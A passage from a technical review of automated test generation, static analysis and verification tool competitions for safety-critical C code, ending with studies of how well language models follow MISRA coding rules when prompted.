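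Kurian, in *On the Effectiveness of Automatic Test Case Generation for Safety-Critical Software*, a doctoral thesis on the same 37 programs, uses a controller for a car's wing mirrors as an example. If the driver has switched on automatic closing, the mirrors fold when the car locks. Otherwise they stay as the driver set them. The logic comes down to this:

```c
void mirrors(const struct in *in, struct out *out)   /* one execution cycle */
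{
    if ((in->ctrl == LOCKED) && in->automatic) {
        out->mirror[0] = CLOSED;
        out->mirror[1] = CLOSED;
    } else {
        out->mirror[0] = in->mirror[0];
        out->mirror[1] = in->mirror[1];
    }
    out->state = in->ctrl;                           /* LOCKED or UNLOCKED */
}
```

A useful test may need several cycles, for example one that unlocks the car and one that locks it again. The toolchain that Kurian and colleagues built, called TECS, therefore wraps the C function in a test driver:

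```
set the outputs and the state to their starting values
visited = empty set
while the current state is not in visited:
    add the current state to visited
    take new inputs
    run one execution cycle
```

The loop stops as soon as the program returns to an earlier state. The mirror controller starts in the locked state. If the first input keeps the car locked, the state repeats and the test ends after one cycle. If the first input unlocks the car, the test runs a second cycle, which must end in one of the two earlier states. Symbolic execution finds five paths, two that end after one cycle and three that end after two.

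To supply the inputs, TECS reads the type declarations in the C code and lists every elementary field, including each element of each array. The mirror controller's four fields are the lock signal, the automatic-closing switch and the two mirror positions. TECS can make this list only because the input has a fixed shape. It then passes the fields to one of three tools.

KLEE performs symbolic execution with a symbol for each field, while CBMC looks for field values that reach each coverage target. AFL, a tool popular for finding security vulnerabilities, runs the program on randomly mutated inputs without analysing its logic. It keeps the inputs that reach new code as starting points for further mutations.

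Finally, TECS converts the returned values into test scripts and runs them on the original diagram in SCADE's test environment, which measures observable MC/DC. This version of MC/DC also requires a condition's effect to show up in a value an observer can see. SCADE counts each block and connection in the diagram as a target too.

None of the tools targeted exactly this measure. CBMC came closest, since it can target MC/DC in the C code. AFL saved inputs that reached new branches, and KLEE saved only tests that executed new statements. For the mirror controller, two tests with the car locked, one with automatic closing on and one with it off, execute every statement. But they don't show that the lock signal affects the result, so they miss part of MC/DC even though KLEE has analysed the path that would show it. KLEE's scores are therefore somewhat lower than its analysis would allow.

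### Coverage and running times

Each program has about 30 to 1,000 lines of C, plus some 8,000 lines of type declarations. Every tool had up to five hours per program. The table summarises the observable MC/DC coverage that Kurian and colleagues measured for each program.

| Source of the tests | Median coverage | Lowest coverage | Programs with at least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFL | 70.4% | 6.2% | 8 of 37 |
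| CBMC | 90.9% | 46.3% | 20 of 37 |
| KLEE | 90.6% | 72.1% | 20 of 37 |
| KLEE and CBMC | 94.4% | 73.5% | 29 of 37 |
| All three | 94.4% | 79.4% | 31 of 37 |

KLEE had the highest coverage, alone or tied, on 26 programs, CBMC on 24 and AFL on 8. KLEE and AFL differed most on a program that updates the train's data after an emergency message, where KLEE covered 93.4% in 15 seconds and AFL covered 6.2% in five hours. Most of the code that AFL missed runs only on a few input values, which random mutation rarely produces. AFL had the lower coverage even though the set-up favoured it. It ran three times on each program and only its best result counted, and Kurian reports that it started from the first test KLEE had found.

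The tools also differed in what they missed. On 15 programs, the combined tests of KLEE and CBMC covered more than either set alone. Adding AFL's tests raised coverage on eight programs, by 0.2 to 8.4 percentage points. On one of them, AFL's tests alone covered more than the other two sets combined, because AFL by chance produced a truth value that nothing led KLEE or CBMC to generate.

KLEE finished in under a minute on 29 programs and CBMC on 20. KLEE reached its five-hour limit on only one program, the one for shunting, in which railway staff sort vehicles into trains. It had explored 15,196 paths by then, far more than in any other program, and 25 of the 37 programs had ten paths or fewer. Kurian logged the solver queries for twelve programs that took long relative to their number of paths, and no query took more than a millisecond. KLEE needed 31 minutes to explore three paths in one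 program, which Kurian attributes to setting up symbols for the program's large input structures.

CBMC had more trouble. The loop ban guarantees that every loop has a constant limit, but the limit may still be too large for the tool. Kurian and colleagues first let CBMC copy out each loop up to its limit, and it ran out of memory on six programs that loop over large arrays, on a machine with 150 GB. They then capped the copies at 1,000 per loop. Mostly because of the cap, CBMC reached only 46.3% and 56.3% coverage on two of the six programs, whereas KLEE reached 84.5% and 93.7%.

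Most of the missing coverage in the six weakest programs instead comes from the driver never visiting a state twice. For example, in two of the shunting program's states, the train waits for a message from the ground and falls back to a degraded mode if none arrives within a set number of cycles. A test of the fallback would have to stay in the same state for all those cycles, but the driver stops after the first repeat.

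Only three of the 37 programs have more than one state. For the other 34, the driver runs one cycle, or two if the program has a type of transition whose effects appear a cycle late. The driver would also treat `step` from the previous section as having one state, because it counts only the states of the state machine, not stored data such as `slot`. It would therefore stop before the tenth cycle, when `slot` returns to 0. So the good results are little evidence of how well test generation handles behaviour that builds up over many cycles, which was the hardest to verify in the previous section.

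### CBMC on Ansaldo's train-control code

More than a decade earlier, a group at the University of Genoa had used CBMC to generate tests for another on-board unit, made by the signalling company Ansaldo STS. European rail guidelines called for tests covering every branch of software at the highest safety level, and the company's experts wrote those tests by hand. For each uncovered branch, an expert picked a path to it, worked out the conditions on the inputs and solved them.

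Angeletti, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2010), in *Using Bounded Model Checking for Coverage Analysis of Safety-Critical Software*, automated this with a trick. They placed the assertion `assert(0)`, which always fails, in the branch they wanted to reach:

```c
if (a == 0) {
    assert(0);        /* always fails, so a counterexample is a test */
    ...
}
```

CBMC then searches for inputs that make the assertion fail, and any inputs it finds are a test for that branch. Here it immediately returns `a = 0`. If `a` is a 64-bit integer, a random generator would have a 1 in 2⁶⁴ chance of finding this value on each attempt. Angeletti and colleagues repeated this search for every branch, starting with one copy of each loop body and allowing more copies if some branches remained uncovered.

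The evaluation covered five modules with 74 functions and more than 10,000 lines of C. None of the functions is recursive, and every loop has a maximum number of iterations that is known in advance. CBMC generated 757 tests in 198 minutes, which covered 100% of the branches. The experts had also reached 100%, with 385 tests. A commercial tool that chooses some of its values at random stayed below 90% on every module, even when it generated more than 20,000 tests.

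Generating the tests took 198 minutes of computing, against an estimated 5,775 minutes by hand. The researchers calculated the manual figure by multiplying 385 tests by Ansaldo's estimate that an expert needs 15 minutes for each. The comparison also sets computer time against the time of skilled staff. Ansaldo had an interest in the result, since it employed two of the paper's authors and helped to fund the research. In later slides on 18 modules, *Generazione Automatica di Test per Analisi di Copertura di Software Safety Critical*, Narizzano (2011) put the saving at about 98%, with 11 to 15 hours of computing against 525 hours of manual work, again assuming 15 minutes per test. Even at five minutes per test, computing would take far less time than manual work.

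The group soon found a drawback. In *Automatic generation of high quality test sets via CBMC*, Di Rosa, Giunchiglia and colleagues described the generated tests as of lower quality than the experts', meaning that there were about twice as many and that many were redundant. Suppose a function first checks whether `a` equals 10 and later whether it equals 5. A tool that takes the four branches one at a time may return the tests 10, 6, 5 and 4, although 10 and 5 alone cover every branch. The extra tests are not necessarily worse at finding faults, and Di Rosa and colleagues note that they may even help, but each one takes time to run and maintain.

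The improved method picks a path through as many uncovered branches as possible and uses CBMC to find inputs that follow it. On 27 of 31 modules, this covered every branch that any input can reach, with 2,059 tests. The experts had needed 2,661 and the older method 3,768. Seven of these modules contained branches that no input can reach, which programmers had added as a precaution. The researchers confirmed this by reading the code. The loop ban could save work here, because CBMC can prove a branch unreachable once it has fully unwound every loop.

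The method failed on the other four modules, where coverage stayed between 53% and 66%. They contain functions of several hundred lines with loops. CBMC copies out the loop bodies, which expands these functions to several thousand lines, and it hit its 20-minute time limit. A modern computer would get further than the Pentium 4 with 1 GB of memory used in the test, but the failures have the same cause as those of the six SCADE programs that exhausted 150 GB. Narizzano's slides contain a smaller example, a matrix multiplication made up of little more than nested loops with fixed limits. Both of the group's newer CBMC methods ran out of memory on it, while CUTE, a tool that combines symbolic execution with ordinary runs of the program, covered it completely in under a second.

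### How much the bans contribute

These results show that test generators work well on code that obeys the three bans, but not that the bans are the reason, because neither group wrote the same programs without the restrictions and ran the same tools on them. The comparison with AFL doesn't settle this, since AFL ran on the same restricted code. Its poor results show that systematic search beats random search on these programs, which might also be true of unrestricted ones.

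The bans explain part of the success. They keep every path finite, so Kurian and colleagues could run KLEE without limiting path length, and KLEE explored every path the driver allows in 36 of 37 programs.

Half of the railway programs have four paths or fewer because they are small components that mostly check or store a message, not because of the bans. The loop over sixteen sensors in `step` is compatible with every rule that KCG follows, but it led to path explosion. A language model that obeys the bans could still write a function with far more branches.

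The simple inputs depend on rules beyond the three bans. TECS can list all input fields because KCG never produces null pointers, two pointers to the same record, or records that point to others of their kind. The heap ban doesn't rule out any of these, since a program can build a linked list from records in a fixed array. If a function takes two pointers to records of the same type, a test generator has to tell apart five cases, because either pointer may be null and, if neither is, both may point to the same record. With ten such pointers, there are 678,570 cases.

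KCG's rule on array indices probably helps too. If an index depends on an input, the solver has to consider every element the program might read or write. The rule largely prevents this.

Ansaldo's code is a partial check on how much these extra rules matter. It contains pointers, function pointers, nested records and nested loops, and its precautionary branches suggest that people wrote it. CBMC still covered every reachable branch in 27 of 31 modules. The stricter rules are therefore not essential for good results, at least when using CBMC to achieve branch coverage, which is easier than achieving observable MC/DC. However, the only restrictions Di Rosa and colleagues mention are the absence of recursion and `goto`, and they do not say whether the code uses the heap. CBMC also tested each function separately, with stand-ins for functions whose code it didn't have, which kept each problem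 small.

*Automated Test Generation using Model-Checking* adds some support from a third company, the train maker Bombardier Transportation. Enoiu, Causevic and colleagues generated tests for 157 of the company's programs and found that their tool scaled well for most of them. They too had no unrestricted programs for comparison.

Applying these results to model-written code is therefore a large extrapolation. The 37 SCADE programs come from a single project, and a deterministic generator wrote their C in a uniform style. A language model told to avoid recursion, the heap and unbounded loops would give a test generator paths that end, but it might still produce loops with a limit of 100,000, functions that take several pointers to the same array, or indices that come straight from a sensor. A team that wants results like RFI's would do well to forbid these too and keep each function small.

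### Tests without expected results

A test consists of inputs and an expected result, and so far the tools have supplied only the inputs. Determining the expected result is called the test-oracle problem. A generator that works from the code can calculate what the program does with an input, but not what it should do.

TECS can use the program's own output as the expected result. For the mirror controller, it generates a test that unlocks the car, then locks it with automatic closing switched on, and records that both mirrors close. If an engineer had mistakenly written OPEN for the first mirror, TECS would generate the same inputs and record that the first mirror stays open. The test would pass with the same coverage. Kurian and colleagues call such a check "trivially true" for the program it came from. It becomes useful later, when it can reveal that a new version behaves differently from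 the old one.

A tool can report some faults, such as a crash or a write outside an array, without a specification or an expected result. But KCG's rules already exclude most faults of this kind, so tests of code that follows them depend even more on a good oracle.

For most of the 37 programs, RFI's engineers had not yet written any tests, so they took the generated inputs and added expected outputs by hand from the requirements documents. Kurian reports that this took a few minutes per test. The tests revealed seven previously unknown faults in four programs. These included filling an array from the second element instead of the first, writing the wrong amount of data to a queue, updating related variables in the wrong order and producing a value outside the expected range. Two algorithms did not follow the logic in the requirements.

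All seven faults were in programs that obey the three bans and every other rule of SCADE. The faults were in the diagrams, which KCG had translated faithfully into C, so back-to-back testing of the C code against the diagrams would have found none of them.

The remaining fault was a missing update of a stored variable. Coverage is limited in finding such faults because missing code has no branches to cover. A generator that works from the code will not search for inputs that matter only to an unimplemented requirement. The engineers found this fault because a test that TECS had generated for other reasons exposed it, and they knew from the documents what the variable should contain.

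The time savings also have to be weighed against the need for an oracle. For three programs, Kurian compared the combined tests from KLEE and CBMC with RFI's existing tests, which an engineer had designed from the requirements.

| Program | Manual tests: time and coverage | Generated tests: time and coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Shunting | 16 hours, 95% | about 8 hours, 92.1% |
| Gaps in radio coverage | 6 hours, 94% | 8 minutes, 97.5% |
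| Level crossings | 9 hours, 80% | 37 minutes, 86.8% |

These hours come from the engineer who did the work, so they are better evidence than Ansaldo's flat rate. But they include the time the engineer spent studying the requirements, a step the tools skipped. The manual tests for shunting also covered the fallback after a missing message, because the requirements describe it.

If people have to add the expected results, the number of tests matters more than the computing time. KLEE produced 197 tests for the 37 programs and CBMC produced 504, with similar median coverage. At five minutes per test, writing the expected results would take about 16 hours for KLEE's tests and 42 hours for CBMC's. The redundant tests that Di Rosa and colleagues set out to remove would add to this manual work.

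A team that uses a language model faces the same problem, whether or not the code obeys the bans. The model could also generate the expected results, but if its code is based on a wrong interpretation of the requirement, its tests may repeat the mistake.

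## Static analysis, tool competitions and fault records of human-written software

Airbus's flight-control software is far larger than the railway programs, and a static analyser that relies on two of the three bans has proved whole flight-control programs free of run-time errors.

### Astrée on Airbus flight-control software

The Astrée analyser uses abstract interpretation to look for overflows, divisions by zero and out-of-bounds array accesses. Engineers have to investigate each false alarm by hand, so Astrée's developers aimed for none.

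Astrée accepts only C programs without recursion, dynamic memory allocation or concurrent execution, according to *Symbolic Methods to Enhance the Precision of Numerical Abstract Domains*, a paper on two of the analyser's techniques. Without dynamic memory allocation, a program has a fixed list of variables, so the analyser can keep a description of each. Without recursion, a program has finitely many call chains, so the analyser can analyse a function separately for each one.

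Astrée does not need the loop ban, because it can widen its ranges to cover any number of iterations. The flight-control programs have main loops that run billions of times, thousands of global variables, and floating-point arithmetic throughout.

Programs that obeyed the two bans still needed a specialised analyser. In *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software*, Blanchet, Mauborgne and colleagues describe how they refined a general-purpose analyser for one family of programs and gave users parameters for adapting it to each program. One refinement is widening with thresholds, in which the analyser tries to stop widening at values from a list.

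The function `step` from the section on theory shows why thresholds matter. It stores a count in the 16-entry table `history` at index `slot`, which goes from 9 back to 0. The analyser starts with `slot` at 0 and finds that after one cycle it may also be 1. If it then widens the range to the largest unsigned integer, it raises a false alarm at `history[slot]`. If 9 is on the list of thresholds, it tries the range 0 to 9 first. Adding one gives 1 to 10, and the test `slot == 10` turns 10 into 0, so the range stays within 0 to 9 and the access is safe. A threshold of 10 would not work, because the range would then reach 11, which the test does not reset to 0.

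Other false alarms need a new kind of description. Control software smooths sensor readings with digital filters, which compute each output from earlier ones. An example is

y₀ = 1.5·y₁ − 0.7·y₂ + x

where x is the new reading and y₁ and y₂ are the last two outputs. If the analyser keeps a separate range for each output, it has to allow for the largest y₁ coinciding with the smallest y₂. The computed range then grows every cycle until the tool reports an overflow that can never happen. Blanchet and colleagues added a description that keeps the two outputs together inside an ellipse:

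y₁² − 1.5·y₁·y₂ + 0.7·y₂² ≤ k

When x is 0, one cycle multiplies the left side by exactly 0.7. This leaves room for the effect of a new reading, so if readings are limited in size, some value of k always holds.

*Static Analysis of Run-Time Errors in Embedded Real-Time Parallel C Programs* (2012) reports that the developers kept adding and refining such descriptions until no false alarms remained on a family of Airbus control programs of up to a million lines. The resulting analyser took a few hours on a standard server. *The parallel implementation of the Astrée static analyzer* reports analyses of two fly-by-wire programs, neither of which raised a false alarm. The analysis took one hour for a program of 70,000 lines and ten and a half hours for a program of 380,000 lines with a much more complex design.

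This is the best evidence that code without recursion or a heap can be checked at full industrial scale. But checking still takes much work after the code obeys the bans. The two techniques in *Symbolic Methods* alone removed up to hundreds of alarms from compliant programs. The tuning was worth the effort because Airbus's programs resemble one another, so a description added for one filter helped with all the others. A language model that writes a similar flight controller might benefit from the same tuning. But if the model writes each function in a different style, or uses arithmetic that no existing description fits, an engineer may face hundreds of false alarms again.

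Later work relaxed some of the restrictions. *Field-Sensitive Value Analysis of Embedded C Programs with Union Types* extended Astrée to pointer arithmetic and to unions, which store different types of data in the same memory, while leaving most of the analyser unchanged. The developers also adapted Astrée to space software. Thésée, the prototype described in the 2012 paper, analyses concurrent programs whose threads share memory, but it still excludes recursion and dynamic allocation.

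### What the competitions compare

Astrée's developers, like the railway researchers, had no unrestricted versions of the programs for comparison. Two annual competitions run many tools on programs both with and without the banned features. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) reports that this year's Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP) tested 61 verifiers for C on 36,402 tasks. The organisers sort the tasks into categories, partly by the programs' features.

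In the four categories below, a verifier must decide whether a program can ever call a marked error function. It earns two points for correctly proving that the program can't and one for correctly reporting a bug, and it loses 16 or 32 points for a wrong answer. The sister competition, Test-Comp, takes its programs from the same collection. In its branch-coverage part, the score for each program is the share of branches that the generated tests execute.

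The percentages are shares of the maximum score, calculated from the results of SV-COMP (2026) and Test-Comp (2025). UAutomizer ranked first overall for C in SV-COMP. The organisers ran CBMC without its developers' support.

| Category | Best verifier | UAutomizer | CBMC | Best test generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive | 54% | 53% | 42% | 80% |
| Heap | 87% | 61% | 71% | 65% |
| Loops | 74% | 65% | 28% | 81% |
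| ControlFlow | 56% | 50% | below zero | 67% |

ControlFlow is about as hard for verifiers as Recursive, though it would be the easiest category if the banned features were the main obstacle. CBMC scored −228 points in ControlFlow out of a possible 119, which takes at least eight wrong answers. The order of difficulty also differs between the two competitions. The best verifiers score lowest on recursion, where test generators get nearly their highest scores. On heap programs, the best verifiers score high and test generators score low.

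The lists of programs in SV-COMP's *Benchmark Verification Tasks* (2026) explain much of this. ControlFlow contains complex programs such as Windows drivers, parts of the encryption library OpenSSL, and programs that use `longjmp`, a C function that jumps out of several nested calls at once. It has only 73 tasks, compared with 764 in Loops, so a few programs can change its score substantially. Heap consists largely of short programs that handle linked lists, for which researchers have built special tools. One such tool, PredatorHP, earned 92% of the points for memory safety in the LinkedLists category.

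The Loops category includes both loops with a constant limit and loops without one, so its score doesn't measure the effect of the loop ban. Many of its programs are also hard for other reasons, such as multiplication of variables.

Several directories in the Recursive category hold "recursified" programs, which are programs from the Loops category with their loops rewritten as recursive functions. Comparing each rewritten program with its original would isolate the effect of recursion, since the task is otherwise the same. The category scores don't allow this comparison because they combine the rewritten programs with other recursive ones.

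A tool's score in a Test-Comp category depends on which programs the category contains. *Evaluating Tools for Automatic Software Testing* (Beyer, 2026) reports that the organisers merged the Fuzzle category into Recursive for the 2026 round to balance the sizes. Fuzzle generates mazes of function calls that are meant to be hard for test generators. In 2025, the tool KLEEF covered 80% of the branches in Recursive but only a third of those in the 15 Fuzzle programs. If the categories had been merged that year, its score for Recursive would have dropped to 75%. The table uses the 2025 results because Beyer's report on the 2026 round gives only totals. The 2026 winner, FuSeBMC, earned about 58% of the maximum for branch coverage.

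KLEE also took part in 2025. Its coverage in the four categories was between 41% and 54%, while its median on the railway programs was 90.6% by a stricter measure. That fits the idea that restricted code is easier to test, but the gap has other causes too. KLEE had 15 minutes per program in the competition and five hours on the railway code, although it finished most of the railway programs in under a minute. Some branches in the competition programs also cannot be reached, so even a perfect tool would score below 100% on those programs. For example, the branch that leads to the error function can never run in a program that is free of the marked error.

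The kind of software can matter more than any of these features. SV-COMP has 836 tasks from Intel's TDX module, which is security-critical firmware, and the best verifier scored 7% of the available points on them (71 of 1,014). On Linux device drivers, the best verifier scored 78%. A team would learn more about whether model-written code will be easy to verify by trying a tool on its own kind of program than by reading either competition's category scores.

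### Bounded model checking in everyday projects

Competition tools must check a property of a whole program without human help. Engineers usually check one function at a time and choose the property, inputs and loop limits themselves. Kolyakov, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage*, studied this practice in 24 open-source projects. Twelve are C projects that use CBMC, including the kernel of FreeRTOS, an operating system for embedded devices. The other twelve use Kani, a bounded model checker for Rust. The researchers collected 2,005 harnesses, which are short programs that set up inputs for a function, call it and check the result. Only 5.2% of the harnesses showed signs of AI assistance.

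The researchers ran the harnesses with limits of 15 minutes and 6 GB of memory, which they extended for some, and 97.2% finished. The median run took 0.62 seconds. These results are much better than the competition scores, but engineers had kept these harnesses because they worked and had probably removed any that never finished.

Just over half of the harnesses set an explicit loop bound. Among these, the median of each harness's largest bound was two, which allows one iteration in CBMC, and the maximum was 1,515. Every project used unwinding assertions, which failed in only two harnesses.

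So engineers often set loop limits in the harness, whereas the loop ban would put them in the source code. A harness might restrict a message to four bytes so that the loop over its contents stays short. The proof then covers only messages of up to four bytes, but the deployed function will accept longer ones. If the code itself rejects anything longer than four bytes, the same proof covers every message the function accepts. Engineers can instead write loop invariants, which work without a bound, but only three of the 24 projects contained any.

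Fifty-seven harnesses did not finish, nearly all because they ran out of time or memory. Kolyakov and colleagues found that 22 of them involved features such as unbounded loops, recursion or buffers of symbolic size. This count is the closest the study comes to measuring the benefit of banning such features, and it suggests that they cause many of the failures but not most. The researchers did not count how many successful harnesses involved the same features, so the failure rates with and without them are unknown.

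Code length was a poor predictor of verification time. Among harnesses that covered similar numbers of lines, verification times differed by a factor of up to 10,000. Kolyakov and colleagues suggest that loops, the chosen properties and the stand-ins for other functions may explain some of this variation. A limit on function length would therefore not be enough to make verification fast.

A program that never allocates heap memory cannot leak it, so the ban on dynamic memory prevents leaks regardless of a tool's power or settings. CBMC can detect memory leaks, but the check is off by default, and only two of the twelve C projects had enabled it.

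A successful run also proves less than it seems to if the property is wrong. The study found mistakes in the properties or assumptions of 35 harnesses, and 34 of them still completed verification. One harness in s2n-tls, Amazon's library for encrypted connections, was meant to check that two bytes combine into the right number:

```c
assert((hi << 8) | lo == *dest);
```

C evaluates `==` before `|`, so the assertion compares only `lo` with the result and then combines the outcome of that comparison with the upper byte. Whenever `hi` is not zero, the assertion holds regardless of what the function computed. In other harnesses, contradictory conditions kept the program from reaching the assertion. The bans do not affect such mistakes, and an agent that writes both the code and the harness could make them just as people did.

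Verification also covered only part of the larger projects. The 24 projects have between 35 and 12,570 functions, but the harnesses in any one project executed code from at most 264 functions. In FreeRTOS's networking library, the harnesses reached 42% of the functions. Simpler code might make more harnesses feasible, but someone would still have to write them.

### Do rule violations predict faults?

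Many companies adopt coding standards to reduce faults, but the evidence that the standards do this is weaker than the evidence that tools can analyse restricted code.

Les Hatton, a software researcher and early critic of MISRA C, complained that many rules in the first edition were ambiguous. When a revised edition appeared in 2004, he compared the two on the same body of software. He found that far too few of the reported violations of either edition were real faults.

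Hatton's measure depends on a judgement about which violations matter. Boogerd and Moonen (2008), in *Assessing the value of coding standards*, instead used the history of an industrial embedded project, which recorded every version of the code and every reported fault. They ran a MISRA C:2004 checker on the old versions and tested whether versions with more violations also had more open faults. They also counted how many violations of each rule lay on lines that programmers later changed to fix a fault.

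The second method needs a baseline, because a rule that flags enough lines will include some faulty ones by chance. Suppose programmers later fixed 5% of all lines. If a rule flags 200 lines and programmers later fixed 10 of them, it does no better than picking lines at random.

Of the 72 rules that the project's code violated, only a small minority beat this baseline by a significant margin. Many others had no violations on lines that later needed a fix. Overall, the number of violations correlated negatively with the number of known faults. This doesn't mean that breaking rules prevents faults, since programmers may, for example, have found and fixed faults during the same months in which they added a lot of new, non-compliant code.

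Boogerd and Moonen then repeated the analysis on a larger project in *Evaluating the Relation Between Coding Standard Violations and Faults* and found that ten rules were significant predictors of fault location. In a later chapter, *Using Software History to Guide Deployment of Coding Standards* (2009), they applied the approach to three industrial cases and proposed that companies use their own records to decide which rules to enforce and which violations to fix first.

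They also warned that enforcing a rule can make software worse, because every edit has some chance of introducing a fault or exposing a hidden one. Suppose a team finds 1,000 violations, 1% of which are faults, and rewrites all of them. If 2% of the rewrites introduce a new fault, the team removes 10 faults and adds 20. The edits reduce the number of faults only if a violation is more likely to be a fault than its repair is to create one.

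Repairing a violation of one of the three bans can require a substantial rewrite. Replacing the recursive sum over a tree with an explicit stack, as in the section on theory, adds an array, an index and a loop limit, any of which can be wrong. The warning applies less to new code. A language model that writes a bounded loop from the start makes no extra edit, though it could still make mistakes in the more awkward version. The warning applies fully if the model first writes ordinary C and then repairs the violations that a checker reports.

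Defenders of the bans can reply that fault records measure the wrong thing, since Holzmann justified his rules mainly by what they allow a tool to prove. A recursive function may work correctly for years, and so appear in no fault report, yet still prevent an analyser from computing how much stack the program needs. This violation is harmless by Boogerd and Moonen's measure, but it is a serious problem for an engineer who must show that the stack can never overflow. Fault records also omit failures that have not happened yet, such as a heap that runs out after months of continuous operation, and proofs are most valuable for these failures.

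This reply justifies the bans only where someone runs the analysis. Airbus's code had to pass an analyser that checked every line. A team that bans recursion and the heap but relies on ordinary testing has to make the awkward rewrites and gets few of the proofs. The reply also doesn't apply to the rest of MISRA C. Many of its guidelines concern readability or common mistakes, and the main benefit a team could expect from those is a lower fault rate.

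## Experiments on whether language models follow the rules

A subset helps only if the code stays inside it. Most experiments with MISRA's rules relied only on prompt instructions to keep model-written code within the standard, although stronger methods exist.

### Ways to enforce a subset

Stating the rules in the prompt does not guarantee that a model will follow them. A model told never to call `malloc` will probably call it less often, but someone still has to check every program.

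A further step is to give the model feedback from a rule checker. The model writes code, the checker lists the violations, and the model tries again until the list is empty or the attempts run out. An empty list proves compliance only with decidable rules, such as the ban on `malloc`. For undecidable directives, MathWorks' *Undecidable MISRA C:2012 Rules and Directives Supported by Polyspace Bug Finder* warns that the company's checker shows only a subset of the possible issues. The ban on recursion becomes decidable if the team bans function pointers too.

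Fine-tuning trains a model further on compliant code or rewards it for compliance. Like prompting, this makes violations less likely but cannot rule them out.

Grammar-constrained decoding applies a grammar while the model writes. A language model builds text from tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. The decoder discards each token that the grammar does not allow at that point, so every finished program fits the grammar. If the grammar has no `while` and allows only `for` loops that count to a fixed number, the model cannot write the endless wait for the sensor in `collect`. But an ordinary grammar cannot keep track of function names, so excluding recursion takes an extra rule, such as allowing calls only to functions defined earlier in the file. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) point out in *Static Analysis Guidance for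 Secure LLM Code Generation* that the method also requires access to the model's internals. Customers who use a model over the internet usually lack that access, so they need the provider to apply the grammar for them.

If a parser rejects everything outside the subset, every program it accepts is within the subset, whichever model wrote it, because the parser checks only the finished program. Anvil, a system covered in a later section, has such a parser. The model may need several attempts to write a program that the parser accepts.

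### Checksums from five chatbots

Umer (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)*, tested the effect of a prompt alone. Umer asked each of five chatbots once for C++ code that implements popular checksum algorithms and is "100% compliant" with MISRA C++. A checksum is a number calculated from a message so that the receiver can detect corrupted data. Umer then used the commercial checker PC-lint Plus to check the programs, which were 52 to 69 lines long, against the 2008 edition of the rules.

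DeepSeek's program had 13 violations, ChatGPT's 18, Microsoft Copilot's 25, Gemini's 32 and Meta AI's 67. DeepSeek's program also failed to compile. The comparison used only one program per chatbot, so another run could change the ranking. The totals also depend on how the checker counts violations. Twelve of ChatGPT's 18 come from a single line of test data, where the checker reported a separate violation for each constant, such as `0xDE`, that was converted to an unsigned type.

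In Umer's complete breakdown by rule, 44 of the 155 violations are implicit conversions that change whether an integer is signed, 27 are variables or parameters that should have been constant, and 15 are bitwise operations on signed integers. None of the 20 rules the chatbots broke concerns recursion, the heap or loop limits.

Even so, some of the programs break the bans. Gemini's program stores its test data in a `std::vector`, a C++ container that normally takes its memory from the heap. Rule 18-4-1 of the 2008 edition forbids heap allocation, but Umer's table contains no violation of it. A checker can miss this case if it looks only for allocation calls in the programmer's own code. For instance, MathWorks' *MISRA C++:2008 Rule 18-4-1* describes a check that flags `malloc`, `new` and similar calls, but doesn't mention containers. SonarSource lists a `std::vector` as an example of non-compliant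 code under the 2023 edition, where the rule is only advisory.

The loop ban does not show up in the counts at all, because MISRA C++, like MISRA C, sets no general limit on iterations. Two loops from Umer's programs show the difference it would make:

```cpp
for (std::size_t i = 0U; i < data.size(); ++i)   // ChatGPT: data has 8 elements
for (uint32_t i = 0U; i < length; ++i)           // DeepSeek: the caller sets length
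```

A bounded model checker can determine that the ChatGPT loop runs eight times. The DeepSeek loop may run more than four billion times, so an engineer who checks the function by itself has to choose a limit in the harness. Only the ChatGPT loop satisfies Holzmann's rule, but the rules PC-lint Plus checked don't distinguish between the two loops.

### Newer models and a harder task

Öztop (2026) repeated the test with the models of December 2025 and MISRA C:2012 in *Comparative Analysis of the Commonly Used Code Generated by Large Language Models*, a report from Middle East Technical University in Ankara. Six assistants each wrote two programs three times, producing 36 files. One program calculates CRC16, a common checksum. The other encodes messages with Consistent Overhead Byte Stuffing (COBS), which replaces every zero byte in a message so that a zero can mark the message's end. The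 prompts specified both algorithms in detail and required full MISRA compliance.

For CRC16, the assistants averaged between 0.3 and 2.3 violations per file. COBS needs more careful handling of buffers, and the results were worse.

| Assistant | Violations per COBS file | COBS files that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1.0 | 1 of 3 |
| Gemini | 3.0 | 3 of 3, one after a correction |
| ChatGPT | 5.3 | 3 of 3 |
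| DeepSeek | 9.7 | 2 of 3 |
| GitHub Copilot | 9.7 | 2 of 3 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 15.3 | 2 of 3 |

ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot also wrote a decoder that nobody had asked for, so their files contained more code that could break a rule.

Most of these violations have little to do with safety. Of the 132 in the COBS files, 68 break an advisory rule that a function should have only one exit. Models often return early when they detect an error, as most C programmers do. Parasoft reports that MISRA C:2025 no longer applies this rule by default, so about half the violations would disappear under the current edition. Three others are more serious because they involve pointer arithmetic that may produce an invalid address.

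Öztop lists only the most frequently broken rules, and none of the three bans is among them. The list omits 14 violations of required rules, the category that contains MISRA C's bans on recursion and `malloc`. Some of the 14 could in principle be uses of recursion or `malloc`, but a COBS encoder needs neither.

### The 83% reduction

The study with the most runs, *Reducing MISRA violations in LLM-generated code by 83%*, measured how much improved instructions reduce violations. It covered 26 C++ tasks and four models, with 20 runs per condition, and checked the code against MISRA C++:2023. Before the instructions were improved, the models produced 23 to 29 violations per thousand lines. Umer's five programs work out to 494 per thousand lines, but the two studies used different editions of the rules, so the difference does not show that the models had improved.

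The researchers condensed the long rule texts into short instructions. Each model then received the instructions for the three, five or ten rules it broke most often. Violations fell by 44% to 83%, reaching about four per thousand lines for GPT-5 and o3. Violations of rules that the instructions did not mention also fell.

An advisory rule against standard integer type names, such as `int`, dominated the initial violations. A model can comply by writing `std::int32_t` instead, which leaves the program's loops, calls and memory use unchanged. The reported reductions do not separate the three bans from the other rules. The 83% reduction therefore shows that models respond well to short, specific instructions, but the code may be no easier to verify.

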